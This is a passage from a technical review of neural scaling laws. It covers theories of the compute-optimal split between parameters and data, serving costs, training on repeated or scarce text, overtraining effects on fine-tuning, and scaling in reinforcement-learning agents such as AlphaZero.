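If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for parameters is α. For data, assume that a network needs to see some fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it. The rarest skill it can learn from D tokens then satisfies D × p_n = constant, so

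$$n \propto D^{1/(\alpha+1)} \qquad L - E \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)} \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}$$

The best split follows directly. Learning n skills takes parameters in proportion to n and tokens in proportion to n^(α+1), so compute grows as n^(α+2) and

$$N \propto C^{1/(2+\alpha)} \qquad D \propto C^{(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$$

The split is never exactly equal, but it is close when α is small. For α = 0.35, the exponents are 0.43 and 0.57. The refit of Hoffmann's data agrees poorly with this prediction, since α = 0.348 would imply β = 0.26, but the fitted value was 0.366.

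Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each task abruptly, but the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly, roughly as predicted. For language, they clustered 10,000 tokens by which parameters a small model relied on to predict them. Cluster sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, against the −1.08 they expected from the losses of the Pythia models. This is weak support, because they put the uncertainty in the measured slope at 0.2 or more. The expected slope is also uncertain because it comes from a fit that didn't include a floor on the loss.

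The researchers think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, since the loss on most tokens improves gradually. They also treat skills as independent, but *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

The predicted split depends on the order in which skills are learned. In the "Domino" model of *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the number of training steps is proportional to the number of skills learned, however rare the later ones are. Parameters and steps then have the same exponent, which gives an equal split at a fixed batch size. The paper finds this closer to published scaling laws but does not claim the Domino model fully describes them.

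### Theories that derive the split

Two other papers derive the split mathematically for synthetic data. Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, found a linear relation between the best model size and the best amount of data, and found that more complex inputs shift some of the budget towards the model. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, made the argument more rigorous for data generated by an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error of a finite network is at most the sum of a term that falls as 1/N and a term that falls as 1/D. Because the exponents match, N grows as the square root of C.

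This predicts Hoffmann's split but not the loss curve. With both exponents equal to 1, the excess loss would fall as C^(−0.5), while the refitted formula for language gives about C^(−0.18). The result also concerns an upper bound on the error of an ideal learner that makes perfect use of its data, so it leaves out the effects of actual training.

Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, include those effects. In their model, each input is a long list of random numbers, and the j-th has a typical size of j^(−a). The correct answer is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights j^(−b). The learner sees only N random mixtures of the numbers and learns one weight for each, using every example once. Its loss has four parts:

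- **capacity**, the error that N mixtures cannot remove;
- **learning time**, the error that remains because training stopped early;
- **distortion**, error from the random mixing that training removes only slowly;
- **gradient noise**, error from estimating each update from few examples.

Hoffmann's formula has counterparts only to capacity and learning time. Which parts matter at the optimum depends on a and b:

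| Phase | Range | Trade-off at the optimum | Best N grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | a > 1/2, b < 1/2 | learning time and capacity | C^(1/(2a+1)), slower than the square root |
| Ib | a and b < 1/2, a + b > 1/2 | learning time and capacity | C^(1/2) |
| Ic | a < 1/4, b > 1/2 | learning time and capacity | faster than the square root |
| II | a > b > 1/2 | learning time and distortion | C^(b/(a+b)), slower than the square root |
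| III | b > a > 1/2 | gradient noise and distortion | C^(1/2) |
| IVa | a from 0.29 to 1/2, b > 1/2 | gradient noise and capacity | C^(1/2) |
| IVb | a from 1/4 to 0.29, b > 1/2 | gradient noise and learning time | faster than the square root |

Phase III shows how an equal split can arise whatever the exact values of a and b. Gradient noise falls as D^(−2+1/(2a)) and distortion as N^(−1)D^(−1+1/(2a)). Setting them equal cancels everything that depends on a:

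$$D^{-2+1/(2a)} = N^{-1}\,D^{-1+1/(2a)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D = N$$

up to a constant factor. Paquette and colleagues suggest that the square root may be a universal law because it covers a large part of the map. But the area of a region does not tell us whether language belongs in it, and their learner is linear. Some of the region also depends on the training method. In phase IVa, the square root holds when the learning rate is as high as stability allows. With the best learning rate instead, a = 0.4 and b = 1 give an exponent of 0.53.

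The model can also be used to check Hoffmann's methods, because the correct exponent is known. In one simulation where theory gives 0.5, the training-curve method gave 0.508 and the isoFLOP method gave 0.525. In other simulations, the exponents were still changing at the largest sizes the team could reach with a day of computing on one A100 processor.

### Power laws from data that have none

The explanations based on Michaud's skills and Paquette's features both assume a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether that assumption is necessary. They made a random graph of 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links, in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of being linked. A random walk on this graph produced a sequence of nodes, which served as the training text, with each node as a token. All nodes had similar numbers of neighbours, and correlations along the walk decayed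 exponentially. The loss of small transformers trained to predict the next node still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data.

Sampling error alone should produce some power law in data. A program that counts how often one node follows another has an excess loss that falls as 1/D. But the transformers improved more slowly than this, and counting can't explain the power law in parameters because it has no parameter limit.

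The result counts most strongly against the claim that power laws in loss always come from power laws in the data. All the transitions on this graph are about equally common, so there is no steep ranking of skills for a network to learn in order. Michaud and colleagues could reply that they described one route to a power law, which may still be the one that matters for language. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that theories based on features could still hold, because power laws might develop in the network's internal activations even when the data have none.

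They also think the manifold account doesn't apply, because a sequence of discrete tokens has no obvious manifold. But Sharma and Kaplan look for the manifold in a network's activations, so they could ask for its dimension to be measured there. An exponent of 1.03 would imply about four dimensions. A sceptic could also question the power law for parameters, which had only about 7 times less squared error than an exponential curve, compared with 56 times less for a simplified model of language.

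There is good evidence that the statistics of real text do matter. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts β without fitting it to the learning curve. Correlations between tokens n places apart fall as n^(−ν), and sampling noise falls as D^(−1/2), so D tokens reveal correlations up to a distance of about D^(1/(2ν)). If the entropy that remains after n tokens of context approaches its floor as n^(−μ), then

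$$L - E \propto D^{-\mu/(2\nu)}$$

The prediction matched the learning curves of two kinds of transformer on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. It relies on the assumption that networks quickly learn what they can from the nearer tokens, which the researchers expect to be false for shallow networks. The theory covers only data, so it cannot predict the split without α.

### How general is the equal split?

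Barkeshli and colleagues also trained on simplified versions of language. In one, each token depends only on the token before it, and in others, small transformers generated the text. The last column below gives β/(α+β), calculated from their average exponents, all of which they measured with maximal update parameterisation.

| Training data | α | β | Implied exponent for N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
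| Random graph, about 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Language reduced to token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Real text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

These implied exponents are rough. For real text with standard parameterisation, the same calculation gives 0.59, but the direct estimate was about 0.48. For token pairs, the direct estimate also gives an uneven split, with N growing roughly as the square root of D.

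At larger budgets, however, *Skaling* found that the best number of tokens per parameter fell as compute grew. It estimated the best split from the slopes of the loss, without assuming a formula. Extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, this estimate gave 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann's formula gave about 380. If the ratio falls, N should grow faster than the square root of compute.

Theory therefore predicts an equal split only under some assumptions about data and learning, and changing the data or the parameterisation can shift the optimal split. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) similarly warns that scaling exponents are not necessarily universal properties of the data. For language, the equal split is a good empirical approximation.

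Agreement with an equal split is also weak evidence for any one theory. The exponent for N lies between 0.4 and 0.6 whenever neither α nor β is more than 1.5 times the other, so quite different mechanisms lead to nearly the same split. The split is even harder to predict when the data change during training, as in reinforcement learning. Sharma and Kaplan were unsure how to apply their theory there, so the conjecture that agents share the exponent of 0.5 needs to be tested with separate measurements.

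## When should a model be trained away from the compute-optimal point?

The compute-optimal split does not account for the cost of running the model after training, and it assumes that the developer can always get more fresh text. A developer who expects heavy use, or who has little text, can often do better with a different split.

### The cost of serving a model

A finished model needs only the forward pass, so each token it reads or writes for a user takes about 2N FLOPs. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add this to the cost of training and look for the cheapest model that reaches a chosen loss ℓ:

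$$\min_{N,\,D}\; 6ND + 2N D_{s} \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(N,D) = \ell$$

D_s is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime. With the three-term formula for loss, the balance condition becomes

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \left(1 + \frac{D_{s}}{3D}\right)\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Adding 1% to the parameters increases the compute needed for both training and serving, while adding 1% to the training tokens increases only training compute. The extra parameters therefore have to lower the loss by more than the extra tokens would to justify the compute they use, which favours a smaller model trained for longer. If nobody uses the model, D_s is zero and the equation reduces to the earlier one.

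Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects to serve 5 trillion tokens. That is about 17.5 billion requests at an average of 285 tokens each. Sardana and colleagues give two cheaper ways to reach the same loss, one that minimises total compute and one that minimises the bill in dollars:

| Choice | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOPs | Serving FLOPs |
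|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal for training | 30 billion | 1.56 trillion | 52 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 3.0 × 10²³ |
| Least total compute | 16.4 billion | 3.27 trillion | 199 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Lowest cost in dollars | 8.6 billion | 12.1 trillion | 1,410 | 6.2 × 10²³ | 0.9 × 10²³ |

The 16.4-billion-parameter model takes 15% more compute to train but saves 16% overall. The 8.6-billion-parameter model uses more total compute than either of the others but cuts the estimated cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. Generating an answer one token at a time leaves most of the hardware idle, so Sardana's team assumed that training uses 50% of the hardware's peak speed and generation only 1%.

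These figures use Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants. With Besiroglu's corrected constants, a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters needs only about 580 billion training tokens, so serving makes up more of the total compute. Total compute is then lowest with about 14 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens, which saves 31% instead of 16%.

The method also requires the developer to predict demand before training starts, and it saves little when demand is low. Sardana's team found a saving of only 2.6% when matching the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model and serving 200 billion tokens.

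### Ten thousand tokens per parameter

Few of Hoffmann's runs had more than 100 tokens per parameter, so recommendations of 1,000 or more are extrapolations. Sardana and colleagues tested these extrapolations by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. For each model size, loss was still falling at the highest ratio they tried, and scores on standard benchmarks improved as loss fell. They trained only the smallest model beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter, and its run at 10,000 used a batch six times larger than its other runs.

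Extra tokens helped less than the usual fits predict. The three-term formula overestimated the benefit of much longer training when the team fitted it only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter. Including the longer runs also changed the fitted constants a great deal, raising the floor E from 0.17 to 1.45 nats. None of the fitted curves described the smallest model's long runs well.

One possible reason for such unstable fits is that the runs vary too little in their ratio of tokens to parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) analyses the extreme case in which every run has the same ratio. If α and β are also nearly equal, the parameter penalty and the data penalty shrink together as the runs get larger, and the fit can hardly separate them.

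A smaller, longer-trained model still makes sense for a heavily used product, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters is probably lower than the formula predicts. If extra tokens help less than predicted, a small model needs even more of them to match a larger one.

### Llama 3

Meta used both approaches in the same family of models. To choose the size of its flagship, Meta's researchers ran an isoFLOP study at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that they extrapolated the results to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 3,800 times their largest test budget. They predicted an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter, and chose 405 billion parameters.

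Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the ratio in the twenty-token rule. By the corrected three-term formula, a model with 34 billion parameters trained on 640 billion tokens would reach the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. But serving the larger model would take over four times as much compute per token, so the smaller one would have used less compute in total after serving about 11 trillion tokens. These estimates are rough because the formula comes from Hoffmann's runs, which used different text and far fewer tokens per parameter.

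Guo (2024), in *More Compute Is What You Need*, suggests that performance depends mainly on total training compute and hardly at all on the split. Part of the evidence is that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 performs about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which took a similar amount of compute. Guo also found that text compression by open models from several developers improves steadily with the logarithm of compute. Some of this pattern would appear if loss changed little near the optimal split. But the two Llama models come from different generations, so better data or training methods could have made up for a worse split. IsoFLOP curves, which avoid this problem, show a clear minimum.

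### Two ratios for mixtures of experts

Many leading open-weight models are mixtures of experts. They use only some of their parameters for each token, but the hardware has to hold all of them in memory, as *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out. A single ratio of tokens to parameters can therefore be misleading.

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its ratio is 484 if one counts active parameters and 15.5 if one counts them all:

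| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 | 143 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion (calculated from 6ND) | 39 | 39 |
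| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 15.5 |

According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Kimi K2.5 extends K2 with joint training on text and images. AgentWiki, a less reliable source, puts that training at 15 trillion tokens. If these came on top of K2's original 15.5 trillion, the ratios would be about 950 tokens per active parameter and 30 per total parameter. If 15 trillion is the total, the ratios would be close to K2's.

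Moonshot's next model, K3, is larger. Kimi announced it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 104 billion of them as active. Matching K2's ratio of training tokens to parameters would take about 50 trillion tokens counting only active parameters, or 43 trillion counting all of them.

K2 looks heavily overtrained if we count only its active parameters, and slightly undertrained if we count all of them. The twenty-token rule comes from dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so neither comparison can show whether K2's split was a good one.

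### Repeating the same text

Training for longer takes more text, and for many languages and subjects there isn't enough. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes, Hoffmann's formula assumes that the model trains on each piece of text exactly once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured the effect of repeating text. They trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes through the data.

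Repeating the training data a few times did almost no harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

To describe the diminishing value of repeats, Muennighoff's team assumed that a model learns a fixed fraction δ of what remains to be learned from a token each time it sees it. Each repeat is then worth 1 − δ times as much as the one before. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first, the passes add up to a geometric series:

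$$D' = U + (1-\delta)U + (1-\delta)^2U + \dots + (1-\delta)^{R}U$$

For small δ, this is close to

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right), \qquad R^{*} = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

The effective amount of data, D′, is the number of fresh tokens that would be as useful as the repeated text, and it replaces D in the three-term formula. With the fitted R* of 15.4, four passes are as useful as 3.7 passes of fresh text, and 16 passes are as useful as 10.6. The total never exceeds 16.4, however many times the model repeats the text.

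Extra parameters also lose value, since a very large model has little more to learn from a small dataset. The team applied the same discount formula to parameters beyond the best model size for a single pass over the unique tokens. The constant for parameters was 5.3, lower than the constant for passes, so extra parameters lose their value sooner than extra passes. When text is scarce, the best split therefore shifts towards a smaller model and more passes.

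"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" tested its formula for repeated data with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The formula recommended 27% fewer parameters than Hoffmann's, which would mean about 9.5 passes over the data instead of 7, based on the fitted constants. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

This formula fits runs on repeated data better than Hoffmann's does, explaining 78% of the variation in loss instead of 14%. But it cannot describe a run in which more passes or more parameters increase the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues saw such runs and removed the outliers before fitting.

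### A formula that allows for overfitting

*Practical Scaling Laws* finds three faults in Hoffmann's formula when data are scarce. The formula doesn't distinguish unique tokens from repeated ones. With a fixed amount of data, it predicts that a larger model is always better, so it cannot describe overfitting. The loss it predicts also has no upper limit. With the constants published in 2022, it predicts a loss of about 61 nats for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 1,000 tokens, although random guessing from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 10.4.

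The paper proposes a replacement:

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + c\,\frac{N^{\gamma}}{U^{\delta}}$$

L is the lowest loss the model reaches at any point in training, and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats, U is the number of unique tokens, and δ is a fitted exponent. The first two parts of h are the familiar penalties for too few parameters and too little training. The third penalizes overfitting, and it grows with model size and shrinks as unique data increase. The loss approaches L₀ when h is large, and the formula reduces to Hoffmann's when h is small and unique data are plentiful.

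The researchers fitted this and five other formulas to nine sets of runs and predicted runs with more compute or more unique data. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. One exception was in the only language experiment with repeated data that they ran themselves, which used short children's stories. Muennighoff's formula had less than half the error of theirs there when predicting runs with more compute. Their formula was better on Muennighoff's own runs.

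The formula can also balance spending on data against spending on compute. In one example with a fixed budget, raising the price of data a thousandfold, from that of web text to that of expert labels, shrinks the best model from 4.4 billion to 210 million parameters and raises the number of passes over the data from about 3 to 1,250. The researchers chose the example's overfitting constants by hand, so it supports the direction of these changes but not their exact sizes. The same trade-off applies to agents that can reuse stored transitions.

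### When repeats start to hurt

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text more directly, without a fitted formula for the loss. They trained models with between 23 million and 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes over the data, and compared each run with single-pass runs of the same model.

A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Later passes were worth less, and the average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about

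$$2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}\ \text{passes}$$

That is around five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300. Repeating data gave a higher loss than training on the same number of fresh tokens, and the difference was nearly proportional to RN/U, the number of repeats divided by the unique tokens per parameter. Larger models therefore tolerate fewer passes over the same text. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

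About a quarter of the runs on repeated data that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text would have given. Muennighoff's formula cannot produce this result, because its effective data is never less than U, the amount of unique data.

The two studies also recommend different splits. Chai and Xiong found that when the amount of unique text is fixed, model size and the number of passes should both grow roughly as the square root of compute, with size growing slightly faster. Muennighoff's team recommended increasing the number of passes faster than model size. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predicted that the loss stops improving at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and that any further compute makes it worse. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff's team got their best results with 20 to 60 times the parameters and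 passes of a compute-optimal single-pass run.

The training method probably explains part of this gap, but the order of the text also matters. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, repeating one block of text several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out.

### Plentiful compute and fixed data

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With a standard training method, adding parameters or passes over the data eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

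Much of the problem was weak regularisation. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each update, which discourages a model from memorising its data. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best setting for the largest models was about 30 times higher. After the team tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes for each size, the loss fell steadily with model size:

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

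where N is in billions. The best number of passes was 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones, which agrees with Chai and Xiong's finding that larger models tolerate fewer repeats. But there was no longer a size beyond which the loss got worse, even at 140 times the size that Hoffmann's rule would recommend for so little text. The point at which a larger model starts to hurt is therefore partly a property of the training method. Chai and Xiong used a single method throughout, so stronger regularisation might have moved their limits.

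Training several models and averaging their predictions worked better than training one very large model. Kim and colleagues estimate that an infinitely large single model would reach a loss of 3.43, while an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models would reach 3.27. Just three such models together had a loss below 3.43. They estimate that increasing both the size and the number of models could match the standard method with 5.17 times less data. This estimate depends on limits extrapolated from models of at most 1.4 billion parameters.

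Serving such a group of models takes a lot of compute, but the team could avoid most of this by training one 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight. The single model kept 83% of the group's improvement. A developer with little text and plenty of compute can therefore use the compute for training without having to serve a huge model.

The architecture also affects how much a model can gain from repeated data. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data than dense models do, which suggests that their inactive parameters matter when text is scarce. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token, have an advantage over autoregressive models when data is limited.

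Even the sum of separate penalties may be the wrong form when people reuse a small dataset many times. Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, fine-tuned search models on between 5,000 and 320,000 examples until they overfitted. A product of powers, N^(−0.16) × U^(−0.21), fitted the lowest loss better than Hoffmann's sum. In a product, doubling either the parameters or the data reduces the loss by a fixed percentage, whatever the amount of the other.

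### Better data

Training text also varies in quality. Guo cites DeepSeek (2024) for the finding that the optimal number of tokens per parameter is lower for better data, so more of the compute budget should go toward a larger model.

The three-term formula shows one way that cleaner text could shift the compute-optimal point toward larger models. Suppose each token of cleaner text teaches a model as much as two tokens of the old text. The data penalty is then lower at every value of D, and at a fixed compute budget the best model is about 1.4 times as large and trains on about 30% fewer tokens. The best ratio of tokens to parameters falls by half, from about 20 to 10, but the exponents stay the same. The exponent for parameters, β/(α+β), increases only if better text also makes the data penalty fall faster as D grows. If β rose from 0.366 to 0.40 and α did not change, the exponent would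 go from 0.51 to 0.53.

A ratio of tokens to parameters measured on one collection of text may not suit another, even if the scaling exponents are the same. Differences in text quality also make models harder to compare, since a developer with cleaner text can reach a given loss with fewer tokens.

Removing poor text improves quality but leaves less to train on, so the rest has to be repeated more. Muennighoff's team kept the quarter of their text that a model trained on Wikipedia could predict best, and trained on it almost twice to reach 84 billion tokens. This improved benchmark results. Removing passages that overlapped with others left 21 billion tokens, which they trained on four times, and this did not help. They also stretched the supply by adding computer code, which could replace up to half of the training tokens without lowering scores on natural-language tasks.

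### The cost to later fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model before releasing it, for example to follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that overtraining can make fine-tuning less successful. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, each on the same data.

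Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as it trained on more tokens. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on other standard benchmarks. The 3-trillion-token version performed about as well as one trained on half as many tokens. Performance after fine-tuning began to decline at around 2.5 trillion training tokens, or 2,500 per parameter.

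The checkpoints came from a single run, so they also differed in learning rate. To rule out learning rate as the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, each with its own complete schedule, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters did more damage the longer a model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Longer training improves a model but also makes it more sensitive to later changes, and eventually the extra sensitivity outweighs the improvement. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage but can limit how much the model learns from the new data.

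Continued pretraining may have a similar problem. *Practical Scaling Laws* cites a 2025 paper by Liew and Kato that found diminishing returns when developers train an overtrained model further.

It is unclear how common this decline is among larger models. Springer's team did not see it in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B, at nearly 1,900, is much closer to the ratio at which OLMo-1B got worse. A developer training a small model this long can check for the problem by fine-tuning checkpoints during the run, since it does not show up in the loss before fine-tuning.

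## Does the split hold for agents that learn from fresh experience?

In reinforcement learning, a fixed compute budget is split between network size, N, and the number of interactions with the environment, T. Each interaction takes compute roughly proportional to N, so the budget again fixes the product of N and T. The best split is harder to find than for text because an agent's average return may not improve smoothly as it learns.

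Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, use StarPilot, a simple shooting game, to illustrate why there is no reason to expect an agent's score to follow a power law. The agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 more if it survives to the end of the level. Reaching an average score of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but an agent that can do that needs little more skill to reach 15 or 20. The learning curve is steep in some places and flat in others because of how the designers set the rewards. Researchers have avoided this problem either by rating agents against each other or by using compute as the measure of performance.

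### Elo ratings and AlphaZero

The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. If r is a player's rating and s is the player's strength, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}, \qquad r = 400 \log_{10} s$$

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. If the rating rises by c points for every tenfold increase in compute C, strength, as measured by these odds, grows as C^(c/400), so a straight line of Elo against the logarithm of compute is a power law in strength. Elo ratings only compare players with each other, and they make sense only if a player who beats a strong opponent will usually beat a weak one too, so they are useless for games like rock-paper-scissors.

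Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found such a line for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. A tree search uses the network to look ahead from each position, and the network learns from the resulting games. The best rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute until the agents reached perfect play.

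By this slope, an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about 70% of games, which Jones gives as roughly two thirds. It would also win two thirds of games if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so a player with n draws beats a player with m draws with probability n/(n + m). Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Agents Slow Down* that keeping the best of many independent attempts gains exactly 400 Elo for every tenfold increase in attempts. Training on Hex gained slightly more than this for every tenfold increase in compute.

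Results on small boards also predicted results on larger ones. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones found that an agent trained with ten times the compute could reach the same strength using about a fifteenth of the compute for search during a game.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, measured how the best network size grows. They trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five tokens on a board whose quarters rotate. Their networks had between 4 and 256 neurons per hidden layer. With ample training, strength grew as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago. When they used the best network for each budget, strength grew as C^0.55 in both games, or about 220 Elo for every tenfold increase, less than half the slope for Hex. Combining the two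 laws for Connect Four gives

$$N^{0.88} \propto C^{0.55} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \propto C^{0.55/0.88} \approx C^{0.62}$$

The exponent for Pentago is 0.63, and both predictions match the network sizes that did best at each compute budget. Nearly all the compute went into playing games, because the search ran the network up to 300 times per move. The 6ND rule therefore doesn't apply, but compute still grows in proportion to both network size and the number of positions played.

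Neumann and Gros's exponent of 0.62 lies between Hoffmann's 0.50 and Kaplan's 0.73. It may be too high because they used the same learning rate and batch size for every network, and fixed optimiser settings raised the exponent in Porian's experiments on text. Neumann and Gros emphasise the existence of a power law more than the value of its exponent.

If the same law held for Go and chess, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would have played better with networks up to 100 times larger and the same training compute. That is a bold extrapolation, since those games are far more complex and DeepMind used a different type of network. A smaller network also helps in a timed match because the program can search more positions per second.

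### Larger players that play worse

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), the same researchers looked for the source of these power laws by counting how often each board position came up during training. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of the k-th most common position fell roughly as k^(−0.8) to k^(−1.0). This pattern, called Zipf's law, also describes word frequencies. In board games it comes largely from the rules, and even random play produces something close to it, because every game starts from the same position and the possibilities multiply with each move.

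The agents judged the most common positions most accurately, even though these come early in the game and are the hardest to evaluate by search. This fits the theory of Michaud and colleagues that networks learn skills in order of frequency. But the theory's formula, which sets the scaling exponent equal to the Zipf exponent minus 1, would give zero or a negative number here, even though larger networks clearly played better. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that positions are probably a poor stand-in for skills.

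They also found that scaling broke down in two games, Checkers and Oware (a game of capturing seeds). Ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with other settings earned higher ratings.

The cause may lie in how these games end. Players remove pieces until few are left, so many different games arrive at the same nearly empty boards. These late positions are common but matter little, since even a simple search can find the right move. The larger Oware networks were more accurate than the smaller networks on late positions but less accurate on openings. The largest network improved at openings at first, then got worse.

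Neumann and Gros suggest that the network forgets openings because their value keeps changing as the agent's play improves, while the value of a nearly finished game stays the same. They have not confirmed this explanation, and removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem. This difficulty doesn't arise with text, because the correct next token in a training document never changes.

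### Compute as the measure of performance

For the many tasks that have no opponent, Hilton and colleagues defined a policy's intrinsic performance, I, as the least compute that would let a network in the same family reach the same return. Suppose a return of 15 takes at least 10¹⁵ FLOPs to reach. Every policy with that return then has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵ FLOPs, even if its own training took ten times as much.

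On this scale, learning curves became regular enough to fit with an equation much like the one Kaplan and colleagues used for loss during training:

$$I^{-\kappa} = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{T_c}{T}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{1}{\kappa} = \frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

N_c and T_c are fitted constants, and the two terms are the penalties for a small network and for too little experience. If compute is proportional to NT, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), as it does for text. For the easy version of StarPilot, α was 0.318 and β was 0.604, so the best N grows as C^0.65.

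Intrinsic performance equals compute by definition for a run with the best split, so researchers can use it to decide how to divide a budget but not to predict the return from a larger one.

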